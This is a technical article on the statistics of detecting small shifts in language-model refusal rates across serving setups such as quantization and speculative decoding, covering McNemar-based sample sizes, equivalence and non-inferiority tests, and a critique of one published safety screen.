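To detect a one-point shift in a refusal rate of about 90%, a tester may need fewer than 800 prompts or almost 15,000. The number depends on whether both conditions receive the same prompts and, if they do, on how many of those prompts are refused in one condition but not the other.

### The two sample-size formulas

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a shift when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With *n* matched prompts and no true shift, the standard error is √(ψ/*n*), so the estimate has to exceed 1.96√(ψ/*n*). If the true shift is δ, the estimates from repeated tests scatter around δ with a slightly smaller standard error, √((ψ − δ²)/*n*). About 80% of them will exceed a threshold that lies 0.84 of these standard errors below δ. For 80% power, the tester therefore needs an *n* that satisfies

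z₁₋α/₂√(ψ/*n*) + z₁₋β√((ψ − δ²)/*n*) = δ,

where α is the false-alarm rate, β is the chance of missing the shift, and the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = [ z₁₋α/₂√ψ + z₁₋β√(ψ − δ²) ]² / δ².

With separate samples, the number of prompts per condition is

*n* = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / δ².

To detect a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 89%, separate samples need about 14,750 prompts for each condition. A matched design needs about 2,350 prompts in total if 3% of them switch between refusal and non-refusal across conditions, and about 7,850 if 10% do. Each matched prompt is answered once under each condition, so at the 3% rate the matched design needs about 4,700 answers, compared with 29,500 for separate samples.

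The paired formula comes from a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor. Stata's *power pairedproportions* command solves a two-sided version of it by iteration, while Zarathu's online calculator uses the closed form above. The results are practically the same for small shifts. An older formula, published by Olli Miettinen in 1968, gives 2,290 prompts instead of 2,350 in the 3% case. *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* (Lachin, 1992) compared several such formulas with exact calculations. Connor's was fairly accurate and usually gave slightly too many pairs. Miettinen's more refined version was also fairly accurate but sometimes gave slightly too few, and his simpler version tended to underestimate.

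When δ is small, the paired formula gives approximately 7.85 × ψ/δ² prompts. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the number of prompts required, and doubling the flip rate doubles it. Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires about a third more prompts, and a one-sided test requires about a fifth fewer.

The table gives the number of matched prompts needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, with one answer per prompt under each condition. The shift can't be larger than the flip rate, so some combinations are impossible. The last row gives the number of prompts needed per condition if the two conditions use separate samples and the refusal rate falls from 90%.

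| Flip rate (ψ) | Shift of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,570 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 1% | 3,140 | 780 | impossible | impossible |
| 2% | 6,280 | 1,570 | 390 | impossible |
| 3% | 9,420 | 2,350 | 590 | impossible |
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 980 | 150 |
| 10% | 31,390 | 7,850 | 1,960 | 310 |
| Separate samples | 57,760 | 14,750 | 3,840 | 680 |

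The number of flips a test needs depends only on how unevenly they split between the two directions. If flips in one direction are twice as common as in the other, the test needs about 71, which is how many 2,350 prompts produce in the 3% case. If the split is 55 to 45, the test needs about 785.

Kübler and colleagues point out that one must know the flip rate to calculate how many items are needed to detect a 0.2-point loss with 95% probability. At the flip rates they measured, a one-sided test like theirs needs about 35,000 items for a plain rerun (1.3% flips) and about 244,000 for the 8-bit cache (9% flips). Their whole suite for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 25,282 items.

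### What existing prompt sets can detect

Most public sets of refusal prompts are far smaller than this. The next table gives the minimum detectable shift for several of them, again with one answer per prompt, 80% power and a two-sided test. "None" means the test would have less than 80% power even if every flip went the same way.

| Prompt set | Prompts | ψ = 2% | ψ = 5% | ψ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
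| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 100 | none | none | 8.8 points |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 250 | none | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| HarmBench, text requests in its test set | 320 | none | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.7 points | 2.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Larsen's set from AdvBench and HarmBench | 876 | 1.3 points | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

None of these sets is large enough to reliably detect a one-point shift at any of the three flip rates. The figures assume that the prompts are independent, but AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so the smallest shift it can detect is larger than its figure suggests. A tester can allow for this by multiplying the required *n* by the design effect.

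If suitable prompts are scarce, more answers per prompt can make up for some of the shortage. Miller gives a sample-size formula for this case. In the notation used for averaged answers, with *C* for the covariance that shared seeds add, it becomes

*n* = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² [ Var(Δᵢ) + (E( *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *p*′ᵢ(1 − *p*′ᵢ) ) − 2*C*)/*K* ] / δ².

Suppose a prompt set has the same mix as the 400-prompt example, where a tenth of the prompts are borderline and their refusal probability falls from 50% to 40%. With independent seeds, detecting the resulting one-point shift in the overall refusal rate takes about 3,920 prompts at one answer each, but only about 455 at ten answers each. A set the size of AdvBench would therefore be large enough with ten answers per prompt.

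Miller concludes from a similar calculation that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. His example requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference, or about 730 after correcting the same variance error as in his resampling example. His advice is for comparing different models, which often differ by several points. Detecting a one-point difference would require about 6,540 questions under the corrected calculation.

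### When only a few prompts flip

The formulas use a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few flips. The exact version of McNemar's test needs at least six flips to reach the 5% level, and with only six, all must go the same way. Ten flips need a split of at least 9 to 1, twenty need 15 to 5, and a hundred need 61 to 39.

This sets a minimum number of prompts when flips are rare. The number of flips varies by chance, so a tester has to expect about 7.9 flips to have an 80% probability of seeing six or more. That takes 790 prompts at a flip rate of 1%. Kadadekar estimated a rate of 0.16% for changes of batch size after correcting the labels by hand, and at that rate it takes about 4,900 prompts. Tests of these sizes have 80% power only if every flip goes the same way.

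The choice of test matters most when few prompts flip. If 1% of prompts flip, all towards compliance, the exact test needs about 790 prompts for 80% power, the mid-p test about 670 and the bell-curve version about 550, because they need six, five and four flips respectively to reach significance. Connor's formula gives 780 and Miettinen's 570, so Connor's is the safer guide for anyone planning to use the exact test. The gap narrows with more flips. In comparisons by Fagerland and colleagues with a 25-point difference, the average number of pairs needed for 80% power was 42 with the bell-curve version, 43 with mid-p and 49 with the exact test.

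If no prompt flips, McNemar's *z* is zero divided by zero. Fagerland and colleagues sensibly set the p-value to 1 in that case. But a p-value of 1 from 100 prompts is much weaker evidence of no change than a p-value of 1 from 10,000.

### Computing power exactly or by simulation

To calculate the exact power of McNemar's test, the tester first finds the probability of a significant split for each possible number of flips, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely that number of flips is. The statistics program SAS and the R code in *Power Calculations for Exact and Asymptotic McNemar Test* both use this method.

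That calculation covers one answer per prompt. With several answers and shared seeds, simulation is easier. The procedure below uses *s* for the share of answer pairs in which the seed still links the two labels, from 0 (independent answers) to 1 (perfect coupling). When a prompt has the same refusal probability under both conditions, *s* is also the correlation between its two labels.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
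    for each of n prompts:
        draw refusal probabilities pA and pB from the assumed mix
        repeat K times:
            u = random number between 0 and 1
            v = u with probability s, otherwise a new random number
            a = 1 if u < pA, otherwise 0
            b = 1 if v < pB, otherwise 0
        d = average of (a - b) over the K pairs
    if K = 1: apply the mid-p test to the flips
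    if K > 1: z = mean(d) / (standard deviation(d) / sqrt(n))
              significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96
power = share of the 10,000 runs that were significant
```

With the assumed mix from the 400-prompt example and *K* = 1, the flip rate is 5% at *s* = 0, 3% at *s* = 0.5 and 1% at *s* = 1. A tester can check the code against the planning table by confirming that the power is close to 80% at *s* = 0.5 with 2,350 prompts. When pB is set equal to pA, no more than about 5% of runs should produce significant results. Ten thousand runs estimate the power to within about 0.8 percentage points.

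Using the refusal shares observed in a pilot as the assumed mix would count answer noise twice, because the shares already contain it and the simulation adds it again.

The evalci library also simulates power. Chandrahas says that its setting for the link between two models is simplified and that users should treat the results as indicative. The library defaults to a closed formula for two separate proportions, so a tester who forgets to change the method will get a requirement of about 14,750 prompts for the 90% example.

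### Where the flip rate comes from

The tester chooses δ, α and the power but has to estimate ψ, which the two refusal rates restrict only loosely. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives bounds for two medical tests used on the same patients. The share of discordant results is at least the difference between the two rates and at most *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂, the value for unrelated results. For refusal rates of 90% and 89%, ψ can be from 1% to 18.8%, so *n* can be from about 780 to 14,750.

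Some programs accept a correlation between the two labels instead of a flip rate. In an example from Stata, researchers ask the same 100 people how they voted in two elections in which one party's share fell from 53% to 43%. The power is 35% if the correlation between a person's two votes is 0.2 and 87% if it is 0.8. For refusals, a correlation is even harder to guess than a flip rate, and few testers could say in advance whether it is 0.8 or 0.9. If the refusal rates are 90% and 89%, a correlation of 0.8 implies a flip rate of 3.8%, and the test needs about 2,970 prompts. A correlation of 0.9 implies a flip rate of 1.9%, and the test needs about 1,490.

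A low guess for the discordant proportion makes the test too small if the tester fixes the shift in percentage points, as testers of refusals usually do. If the tester plans for a flip rate of 3% and the true rate is 6%, a test with 2,350 prompts has a power of only about 51%. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for animal disease research, describes the discordant proportion as the input "most often guessed badly" and says a low guess is safe because it increases *n*. That is true if the tester fixes the ratio between flips in the two directions, as medical researchers often do. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* has a table of sample sizes in which fewer discordant pairs at a given ratio also mean more participants.

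A null run is the easiest way to estimate ψ, but it usually gives a lower limit, because changing the setup tends to add flips to those that occur anyway. Kübler and colleagues measured a flip rate of 1.3% in a rerun and 12.6% with 4-bit weights. Detecting a one-point loss takes about 1,030 items at the first rate and about 9,900 at the second, so someone who planned a test of 4-bit weights from the rerun would collect about a tenth of the items needed. These rates count flips in correctness, so they are at best a rough guide to flips in refusal. A null run gives a good estimate only when random sampling causes most of the flips and the seeds are independent.

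A pilot that compares the two real conditions is better. It should use the same kind of prompts, temperature, seeds and labelling method as the main test, so that its flip rate includes false flips from labelling errors. But small pilots are imprecise. If 15 of 500 prompts flip, the estimated flip rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%, so detecting a one-point shift could require anywhere from 1,430 to 3,840 prompts. A cautious tester would plan with a value near the upper end.

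The tester can also correct the estimate during the main test. After half of the prompts, a colleague or a script counts the flips without revealing their direction, and the tester adds prompts if there are more flips than expected. This does not raise the false-alarm rate of McNemar's test, because when there is no shift, each flip is equally likely to go either way, however many there are. If the tester saw the direction before deciding whether to add prompts, the false-alarm rate could rise.

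### Refusal rates near 0% or 100%

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About two dozen prompts per model would be enough to detect a gap that wide. Changing the serving condition usually shifts the refusal rate much less, and the number of prompts needed to detect a small shift depends on the starting rate. With separate samples, detecting a one-point fall takes about 38,100 prompts per condition if the starting rate is 59%, but about 12,900 if it is 91.5%, because the variance of a yes-or-no label is largest at 50%. The maximum flip rate is also lower at the higher starting rate, at about 16% compared with 49%. Published totals aren't enough to work out how far below that maximum the actual flip rate is.

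Over-refusal is now rare in the strongest models. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's refusal rate on harmless requests as among the lowest of any recent model, and its later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that over-refusal is rare. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor.

A refusal rate near zero has almost no room to fall, and most flips that change it are new refusals. Suppose a model refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and a new setup doubles this to 1%. The flip rate must lie between 0.5% and about 1.5%, so a test needs between 1,570 and 4,680 prompts. A half-point shift in the middle of the scale would take more prompts to detect, but half a point is a large change for this model. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the exact test needs at least 7,900 prompts even if every flip is a new refusal, and up to about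 23,500 if the labels under the two conditions are unrelated. XSTest, with 250 harmless requests, would most likely show no refusals under either condition.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that refuses every harmful request in a set. Any flip is a lost refusal, so the flip rate equals the shift, and the exact test can detect a one-point fall with about 790 prompts. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a point, which would still matter to a service that receives millions of harmful requests, takes ten times as many prompts.

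Refusals by separate classifiers are also uncommon in ordinary use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions with that model involved no fallback to another model. To detect a drop in the share of sessions with a fallback from 5% to 4.5% under a new setup, a provider would need about 28,400 sessions per setup if each session could run under only one. A large service may have that many within minutes. An outside tester who pays for every answer would do better to choose matched prompts that are more likely to trigger the classifiers, and to report the rate for those prompts only.

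### Testing several conditions

A tester who compares ten new setups with a baseline, each at the 5% level, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the ten tests are independent. Sharing a baseline makes the tests correlated, which lowers the chance somewhat.

Cochran's Q tests whether the refusal rate differs anywhere among *k* conditions. Let *G*ⱼ be the number of refusals under condition *j*, and *L*ᵢ the number of conditions under which the model refuses prompt *i*. Then

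*Q* = (*k* − 1)[ *k*Σ*G*ⱼ² − (Σ*G*ⱼ)² ] / ( *k*Σ*L*ᵢ − Σ*L*ᵢ² ).

If the conditions do not differ, *Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. As in McNemar's test, a prompt with the same label under every condition has no effect on the result. With two conditions, the two tests are identical. For example, if the refusal totals are 900 and 890 with 30 flips, *Q* is 100/30, or 3.33, which is the square of 1.83. The usual p-value assumes that labels flip about equally often between every pair of conditions. This assumption fails if nine conditions differ only in batch size and the tenth uses 4-bit weights. A significant *Q* does not identify which condition changed.

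Most testers need to know which setup changed, so separate comparisons with Holm's correction are more useful. The tester sorts the *m* p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Comparisons with different strengths of evidence can have the same adjusted p-value, because the procedure never gives a comparison a lower adjusted value than one with stronger evidence. In Chandrahas's table of exam scores, for example, gaps of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

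To plan for Holm's correction across *m* comparisons, the tester can use 0.05/*m* as α in the sample-size formula. Five comparisons then need about 50% more prompts than one. Ten need about 70% more, which raises the 2,350 prompts in the 3% example to about 3,990. The tester can limit the increase by comparing each setup only with the baseline. With ten new setups and a baseline, this takes 10 comparisons instead of the 55 needed to compare every pair.

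Extra answers are most useful under the baseline because every comparison uses it. Miller's formula allows a different number of answers for each model. The following figures assume ten new setups, independent seeds and the borderline prompts from the 400-prompt example. One answer per prompt under the baseline and each new setup would take 3,920 prompts and about 43,100 answers before any correction. Three answers per prompt under the baseline and one under each new setup would take 2,610 prompts and about 33,900 answers. As a rule of thumb, the best number of baseline answers per prompt is roughly the square root of the number of new setups.

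### Looking at the results before the end

If testers check the results as they arrive and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 5%, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced looks, the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test rises from 5% to about 14%, and with ten looks to about 19%.

Medical trials usually deal with this by fixing the number of looks in advance and applying a stricter threshold at each. Anytime-valid tests instead allow any number of looks. A simple one for flips compares a fair coin with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely beforehand. After *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

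*E* = 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ / [ (*b* + *c* + 1) × (*b* + *c*)!/(*b*! *c*!) ].

If flips in both directions are equally likely, the probability that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt, stop when *E* reaches 20 and still have a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. The prompts have to be in random order, because if all the weapons questions came first, an early result would apply only to them.

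The option to stop early makes a shift harder to detect. The exact test is significant after six flips in one direction, but *E* reaches 20 only after eight. With 100 flips, *E* needs a split of 66 to 34 to reach 20, while the exact test needs 61 to 39. A split of 20 to 10 gives an *E* of only 1.2. If the true shift is one point and 3% of prompts flip, *E* typically reaches 20 after about 90 flips, or 3,000 prompts, but by chance it can take much longer. The fixed design has 80% power with 2,350 prompts.

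If the shift is larger than expected, the sequential test can finish much sooner. With a two-point shift and the same flip rate, a split of 16 to 3 is enough, which takes about 630 prompts. Anytime-valid tests therefore suit a team that monitors a service continuously or mainly wants to catch large faults quickly. For a single planned comparison of a small shift, a test with a fixed sample size needs fewer prompts.

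### A plan from pilot to final test

Suppose a team wants to know whether the 8-bit version of its model refuses harmful requests at a different rate from the 16-bit version at temperature 0.7. It has 1,000 independent prompts and wants 80% power to detect a one-percentage-point shift in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

For the pilot, the team picks 400 of the prompts at random and collects five answers to each under both conditions, using the same five seeds. It then scores every pair of answers that share a seed as +1, −1 or 0 and calculates two variances:

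- The variance of the five scores within a prompt, averaged over the prompts, is 0.042. This is the answer noise that remains with shared seeds. With the seeds shuffled it is 0.060, so sharing them removes 30% of the noise.
- The variance of the 400 prompt averages is 0.0104. Of this, 0.042/5 = 0.0084 is answer noise, which leaves 0.002 for Var(Δᵢ).

A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts gives upper limits of 0.050 for the answer noise and 0.004 for Var(Δᵢ). Putting both sets of values into the sample-size formula gives the following prompt counts.

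| Answers per prompt and condition | Prompts needed, pilot estimates | Prompts needed, upper limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,450 | 4,240 |
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,620 |
| 6 | 710 | 970 |
| 10 | 490 | 710 |

One or three answers per prompt would take more prompts than the team has, so it chooses six answers to each of the 1,000 prompts, the smallest number that gives enough power under the upper limits. The standard error would be 0.30 points and the power about 92% under the pilot estimates, compared with 0.35 points and about 81% under the upper limits. If the labeller makes errors on 1% of answers, the observable shift shrinks to 0.98 points and the power under the upper limits falls to about 80%. The team checks these numbers by simulation and writes down the plan before it looks at the direction of any flip.

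The team can keep the pilot answers because it used them only to measure noise. Each of the 400 pilot prompts needs one more answer per condition, with a new seed, and each of the other 600 prompts needs six per condition. The main test adds 4,000 answers per condition to the 2,000 from the pilot, which brings the total across both conditions to 12,000 answers to 1,000 prompts.

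## When a null result shows that refusals have not changed

Suppose the team collects its 12,000 answers and finds that the 8-bit model refuses 0.2 points less often, with a standard error of 0.3. The fall is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.4 points to a fall of 0.8 points. With a million harmful requests a day, a fall of 0.8 points would mean 8,000 more harmful answers a day. If a test of 100 prompts found three refusals lost and two gained, the fall would not be significant either, but the interval would extend to a fall of 5.4 points.

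*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that a significance test can reject the hypothesis of no effect but cannot support it, because the test may have lacked power. A tester can only show that any shift in refusals is smaller than some stated size. A test for harm assumes that nothing has changed, so a small sample favours the new setup. Testing for the absence of harm reverses the burden of proof by assuming that refusals have shifted by at least the stated amount, which a small sample will usually fail to refute.

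Researchers often mistake the lack of a significant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports, 59 of which claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated an equivalence margin in advance. Of his 1,707 comparisons, about 71% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within two points.

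### Two one-sided tests

The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), starts with an equivalence margin Δ, the largest shift that the tester is willing to treat as no practical change. One test tries to reject a fall of Δ or more, and the other a rise of Δ or more. Both must succeed at the 5% level, which requires

(Δ − δ̂)/SE > 1.645 and (Δ + δ̂)/SE > 1.645.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The team's 90% interval runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.3, so its result establishes equivalence within one point.

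Lakens points out that a significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. The table shows one example of each for a one-point margin and a 3% flip rate.

| Prompts | Refusals lost / gained | Fall in refusals, 90% interval (points) | Significant shift? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 / 10 | 0.1 to 1.9 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 150 / 150 | −0.3 to 0.3 | No | Yes |
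| 10,000 | 175 / 125 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 200 / 100 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Yes | No |

The first row is inconclusive, although many testers would report it as no change. In the third row, refusals have shifted, but by less than the tester cares about. *NOLLI* (2026), which introduces a set of English and Korean puzzles, reports this kind of result for four models. Their scores differed significantly between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but were equivalent within the chosen margin of 10 points. With a margin that wide, almost any two serving conditions would count as equivalent.

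Readers may prefer a different margin from the tester's, so *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) also reports the smallest margin each result would support, which is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero. For the first row of the table, this margin is 1.9 points.

### When only one direction matters

A team that tests only harmful prompts may not mind if a new setup refuses more of them. It then needs only the first of the two tests, which is used to rule out a fall of Δ or more. This is a non-inferiority test, and Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes its purpose as showing that one treatment works at least nearly as well as another. For harmless prompts, the team reverses the test to rule out a rise in refusals. A sensible rule is to release a new setup only if the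 tests rule out both an important fall in refusals on harmful prompts and an important rise on harmless ones. Since both tests must pass, each can use the 5% level without a correction.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applied a paired non-inferiority test to a 4-bit format, with 542 programming tasks and a margin of three points. The test established non-inferiority for a model with 3 billion parameters. It narrowly failed to do so for models with 1.5 and 7 billion, where the p-value after Holm's correction was 0.051, but that failure is not evidence that the format made those models worse.

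### Choosing the margin

The European Medicines Agency requires drug companies to justify a margin on clinical and statistical grounds, and says no single rule covers every case. For refusals, expected traffic is a good starting point for setting the margin. If a service receives *N* harmful requests a day and its operator could tolerate *X* more harmful answers a day, the margin is *X*/*N*. Tolerating 100 more answers among 10,000 requests gives a margin of 1 percentage point, while tolerating 2,000 more among a million gives 0.2 points.

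The tolerable loss of refusals depends on how bad each kind of error is. Approving a setup that loses too many refusals exposes people to harm until someone notices, while rejecting a sound one forgoes its savings in computing costs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which uses a two-point margin for accuracy, recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review. A tester can also lower the 5% limit on how often an unacceptable setup passes. One margin does not suit all harmful requests, because losing one refusal in a hundred may be tolerable for song lyrics but not for nerve-gas instructions.

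Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This is a poor rule for safety tests because it gives the smallest tests the widest margins. At a flip rate of 3%, a tester with 100 prompts would get a margin of about five points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives better advice, to fix the margin before seeing the data and base it on something substantive, such as a service target, instead of a round number.

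The meaning of a margin in percentage points also depends on the mix of prompts. Adding 9,000 friendly greetings to the 1,000 prompts in the first row of the table would leave McNemar's test unchanged, but the 90% interval for the fall in refusal rate would end at 0.19 points. The result would then pass a one-point equivalence test, although the greetings don't affect how the model handles harmful requests. The margin and the prompts must therefore refer to the same kind of traffic.

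Axelsson describes two more dangers in medical trials that apply equally here. One is gradual drift. If five successive changes each lowered the refusal rate by 0.9 points, each could pass a test with a one-point margin against the setup before it, but together they would lower the rate by 4.5 points. Comparing every new setup with the original one prevents this. The other danger is that careless work can make conditions look equivalent. If the server ignores a new setting, the two conditions are the same and easily pass the test. A positive control guards against this. Kaplan used one in a study of output quality, and also fixed an equivalence margin of 0.3 rating points in advance.

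### How many prompts equivalence takes

Power in an equivalence test is the probability of establishing equivalence when the shift really is small. Suppose that there is no true shift. The standard error is then √(ψ/*n*), and 80% of estimates fall within 1.28 standard errors of zero. For those estimates to pass, the margin must lie another 1.645 standard errors out, so

*n* ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)² ψ/Δ² = 8.56 × ψ/Δ².

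At a flip rate of 3%, the formula gives about 2,570 prompts for a one-point margin and 285 for a three-point margin. The 0.2-point margin from the traffic example would need about 64,000. The formula uses β/2 because the estimate can fall too close to either margin. A non-inferiority test has only one margin, so it uses β and needs 28% fewer prompts, about 1,855 for a one-point margin.

Singh's planning tables use β where an equivalence test needs β/2, so when there is no true shift, his sample sizes give 60% power instead of the stated 80%. For a two-point margin on the MMLU exam at a typical flip rate, he gives 2,164 questions, but about 3,000 are needed. The mistake also explains his claim that detecting a difference takes more items than establishing equivalence within a margin of the same size. With the correct formula, equivalence takes slightly more, as Lakens says. In the 3% example,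 equivalence takes 2,570 prompts and detection takes 2,350.

Both formulas assume a true shift of exactly zero. If the new setup refuses half a percentage point less often, establishing equivalence within one percentage point takes about 7,400 prompts. The required number grows without limit as the true shift approaches the margin.

### Few flips or none

When no prompt flips, the estimated shift and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the usual interval runs from zero to zero. That would prove equivalence within any margin, even with five prompts. The interval is also unreliable with a few flips. Newcombe (1998) warns in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* that the interval covers the true value too rarely and can extend beyond the possible range.

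Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, solved the problem with a score test, which estimates the standard error on the assumption that the shift equals the margin. Let *b* be the number of refusals lost and *c* the number gained. To rule out a fall of Δ, the tester computes

*Z* = (*n*Δ − *b* + *c*)/√( *n*[2*q* − Δ(1 + Δ)] ),

where *q* is the estimated probability of losing a refusal if the true fall were exactly Δ. It is the larger root of

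2*nq*² − [*b* + *c* + (2*n* + *b* − *c*)Δ]*q* + *b*Δ(1 + Δ) = 0.

The test rules out a fall of Δ or more if *Z* exceeds 1.645. With 20 refusals lost and 10 gained in 1,000 prompts, *Z* for a two-point margin is 1.69, so the result just passes. When Δ is zero, the formula reduces to McNemar's test. The score interval contains every shift that the test does not reject, and with no flips it is simply

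±*z*²/(*n* + *z*²).

If none of 100 prompts flips, the 90% interval for the difference in refusal rates is ±2.6 percentage points. A tester who sees no flips needs at least 88 prompts to establish equivalence within three points and at least 268 to establish it within one.

In Tango's simulations with 30 to 80 pairs, two earlier tests wrongly declared non-inferiority in up to 18.7% of trials at a nominal 5% level, while the score test did so in 3.6% to 5.3%. Tango also reanalysed a trial of two ways to disinfect contact lenses. Both worked for 43 of 44 patients, and only one worked for the remaining patient. The original researchers concluded from a p-value of 0.5 that the methods were equivalent. Tango calls this inference unacceptable, although his own test supports the conclusion for a margin of 10 points, with a p-value of 0.044. It would not have supported it for a margin of nine points.

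The score test uses a larger standard error than the planning formula, so it has less power than planned, and the loss matters when few flips are expected. At a flip rate of 3% and a three-point margin, direct calculation gives the score test about 67% power with 285 prompts, and reaching 80% takes roughly 370 prompts. With 2,570 prompts and a one-point margin, the loss is only about three percentage points.

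The rule of three is a quicker check. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper 95% limit for its probability is about 3/*n*. An event with that probability would be absent from *n* independent cases only about 5% of the time. If none of 300 prompts flips, the upper 95% limit for the flip rate is therefore about 1%. The shift can never exceed the flip rate, so its limit is also about one percentage point. Flips may still happen, because at a flip rate of 0.16%, Kadadekar's corrected estimate for changes of batch size, 62% of tests with 300 prompts would find none.

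### Kadadekar's speculative-decoding screen

In June 2026, Kadadekar applied equivalence testing to speculative decoding at temperature zero. The worry was that a small draft model with weak safety training might influence what the large model says. His Typical-Acceptance Invariance Screen compares answers to the same prompts with and without speculative decoding, using three criteria:

- **Effect size.** Cohen's *h*, equal to 2 arcsin√*p*₁ − 2 arcsin√*p*₂, must be between −0.1 and 0.1 on every task.
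- **Equivalence.** Two one-sided tests must pass on every task with a margin of three points.
- **Identical text.** If at least 99.5% of answers match byte for byte, the setup earns a "strong" label. If fewer match but the other criteria hold, the label is "moderate", so this criterion alone cannot fail a setup.

The core experiment had 16,783 samples from three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models. The 953 prompts included 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 248 questions on bias and truthfulness, and 485 capability questions. Under strict speculative decoding, 90.7% of answers were identical to those from the large model alone. Of the 267 that differed, 10 had a different safety label and one had a different capability label. Under the looser typical acceptance, each model pair had two to four flips in 953 prompts. McNemar's test found no significant shift, but the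 exact test could not have found one with fewer than six flips.

Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 equivalence tests passed. The other two failed on capability questions where both conditions scored 100%, so the estimated standard error was zero and the usual interval broke down. Perfect scores on exam questions would be surprising for models this small. Because both scores were perfect, no answers flipped between conditions. Tango's interval would then be ±0.9 points for the 285 MMLU questions and ±1.3 points for the 200 science questions, so both tests should have passed.

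Some of the reported passes are harder to accept. Kadadekar's program for the equivalence tests takes only the number of prompts and the number of safe answers under each condition. Without data on which prompts flipped, it must treat the two sets of answers as independent. His sample report shows the 3-billion-parameter Llama refusing 79% of 100 AdvBench requests under both conditions, and lists this as equivalent. But the unpaired 90% interval is ±9.5 points, far outside the margin. A paired analysis would pass only if no prompt had flipped, in which case the interval would be ±2.6 points.

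Another reported pass is impossible under either analysis. When Kadadekar switched the arithmetic from one 16-bit format (FP16) to another (BF16), the safety rate of one Qwen pair on the 120 jailbreak prompts rose from 40.8% to 43.5%. With an observed shift of 2.7 points, a tester would need about 7,900 matched prompts to establish equivalence within 3 points, even if every flip went the same way. The other results with small differences may well be sound, but readers can't rely on the "pass" labels in the tables.

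Kadadekar also appears to have ignored the pairing when calculating the minimum detectable shift, which he gives as 7.4 to 8.3 points for each model pair. The formula for separate samples gives a similar 7.3 points for the 468 safety prompts at a refusal rate of 80%. With matched prompts, McNemar's exact test has 80% power to detect a fall of about 1.7 points if all flips go the same way. Pooling repeated runs lowers Kadadekar's figure to about 4.3 points, but the pooling added no information because runs with different seeds gave identical answers at temperature zero.

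The flip counts support a stronger conclusion than Kadadekar's own calculations do. With four flips in 953 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is just under 1%. Even if all four were among the 468 safety prompts, the limit would be about 2%, so the average shift under typical acceptance was within the three-point margin for every pair. This applies to the safety prompts as a whole, but AdvBench's 100 prompts are too few to support the margin on their own unless none of them flipped.

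The effect-size criterion adds little. Kadadekar set the cutoff at 0.1, about four times the largest value in 17 comparisons of AdvBench refusals, then used it to judge the same comparisons. He acknowledges that this is circular and recommends that future users without separate calibration data use 0.2, which is even more lenient. At a refusal rate of 79%, a cutoff of 0.1 already allows a fall of about four points, more than the equivalence margin. He also tried setting the cutoff with ten of the comparisons and checking it on the other seven, but 16 of the 17 values were exactly zero, so this check was almost certain to pass.

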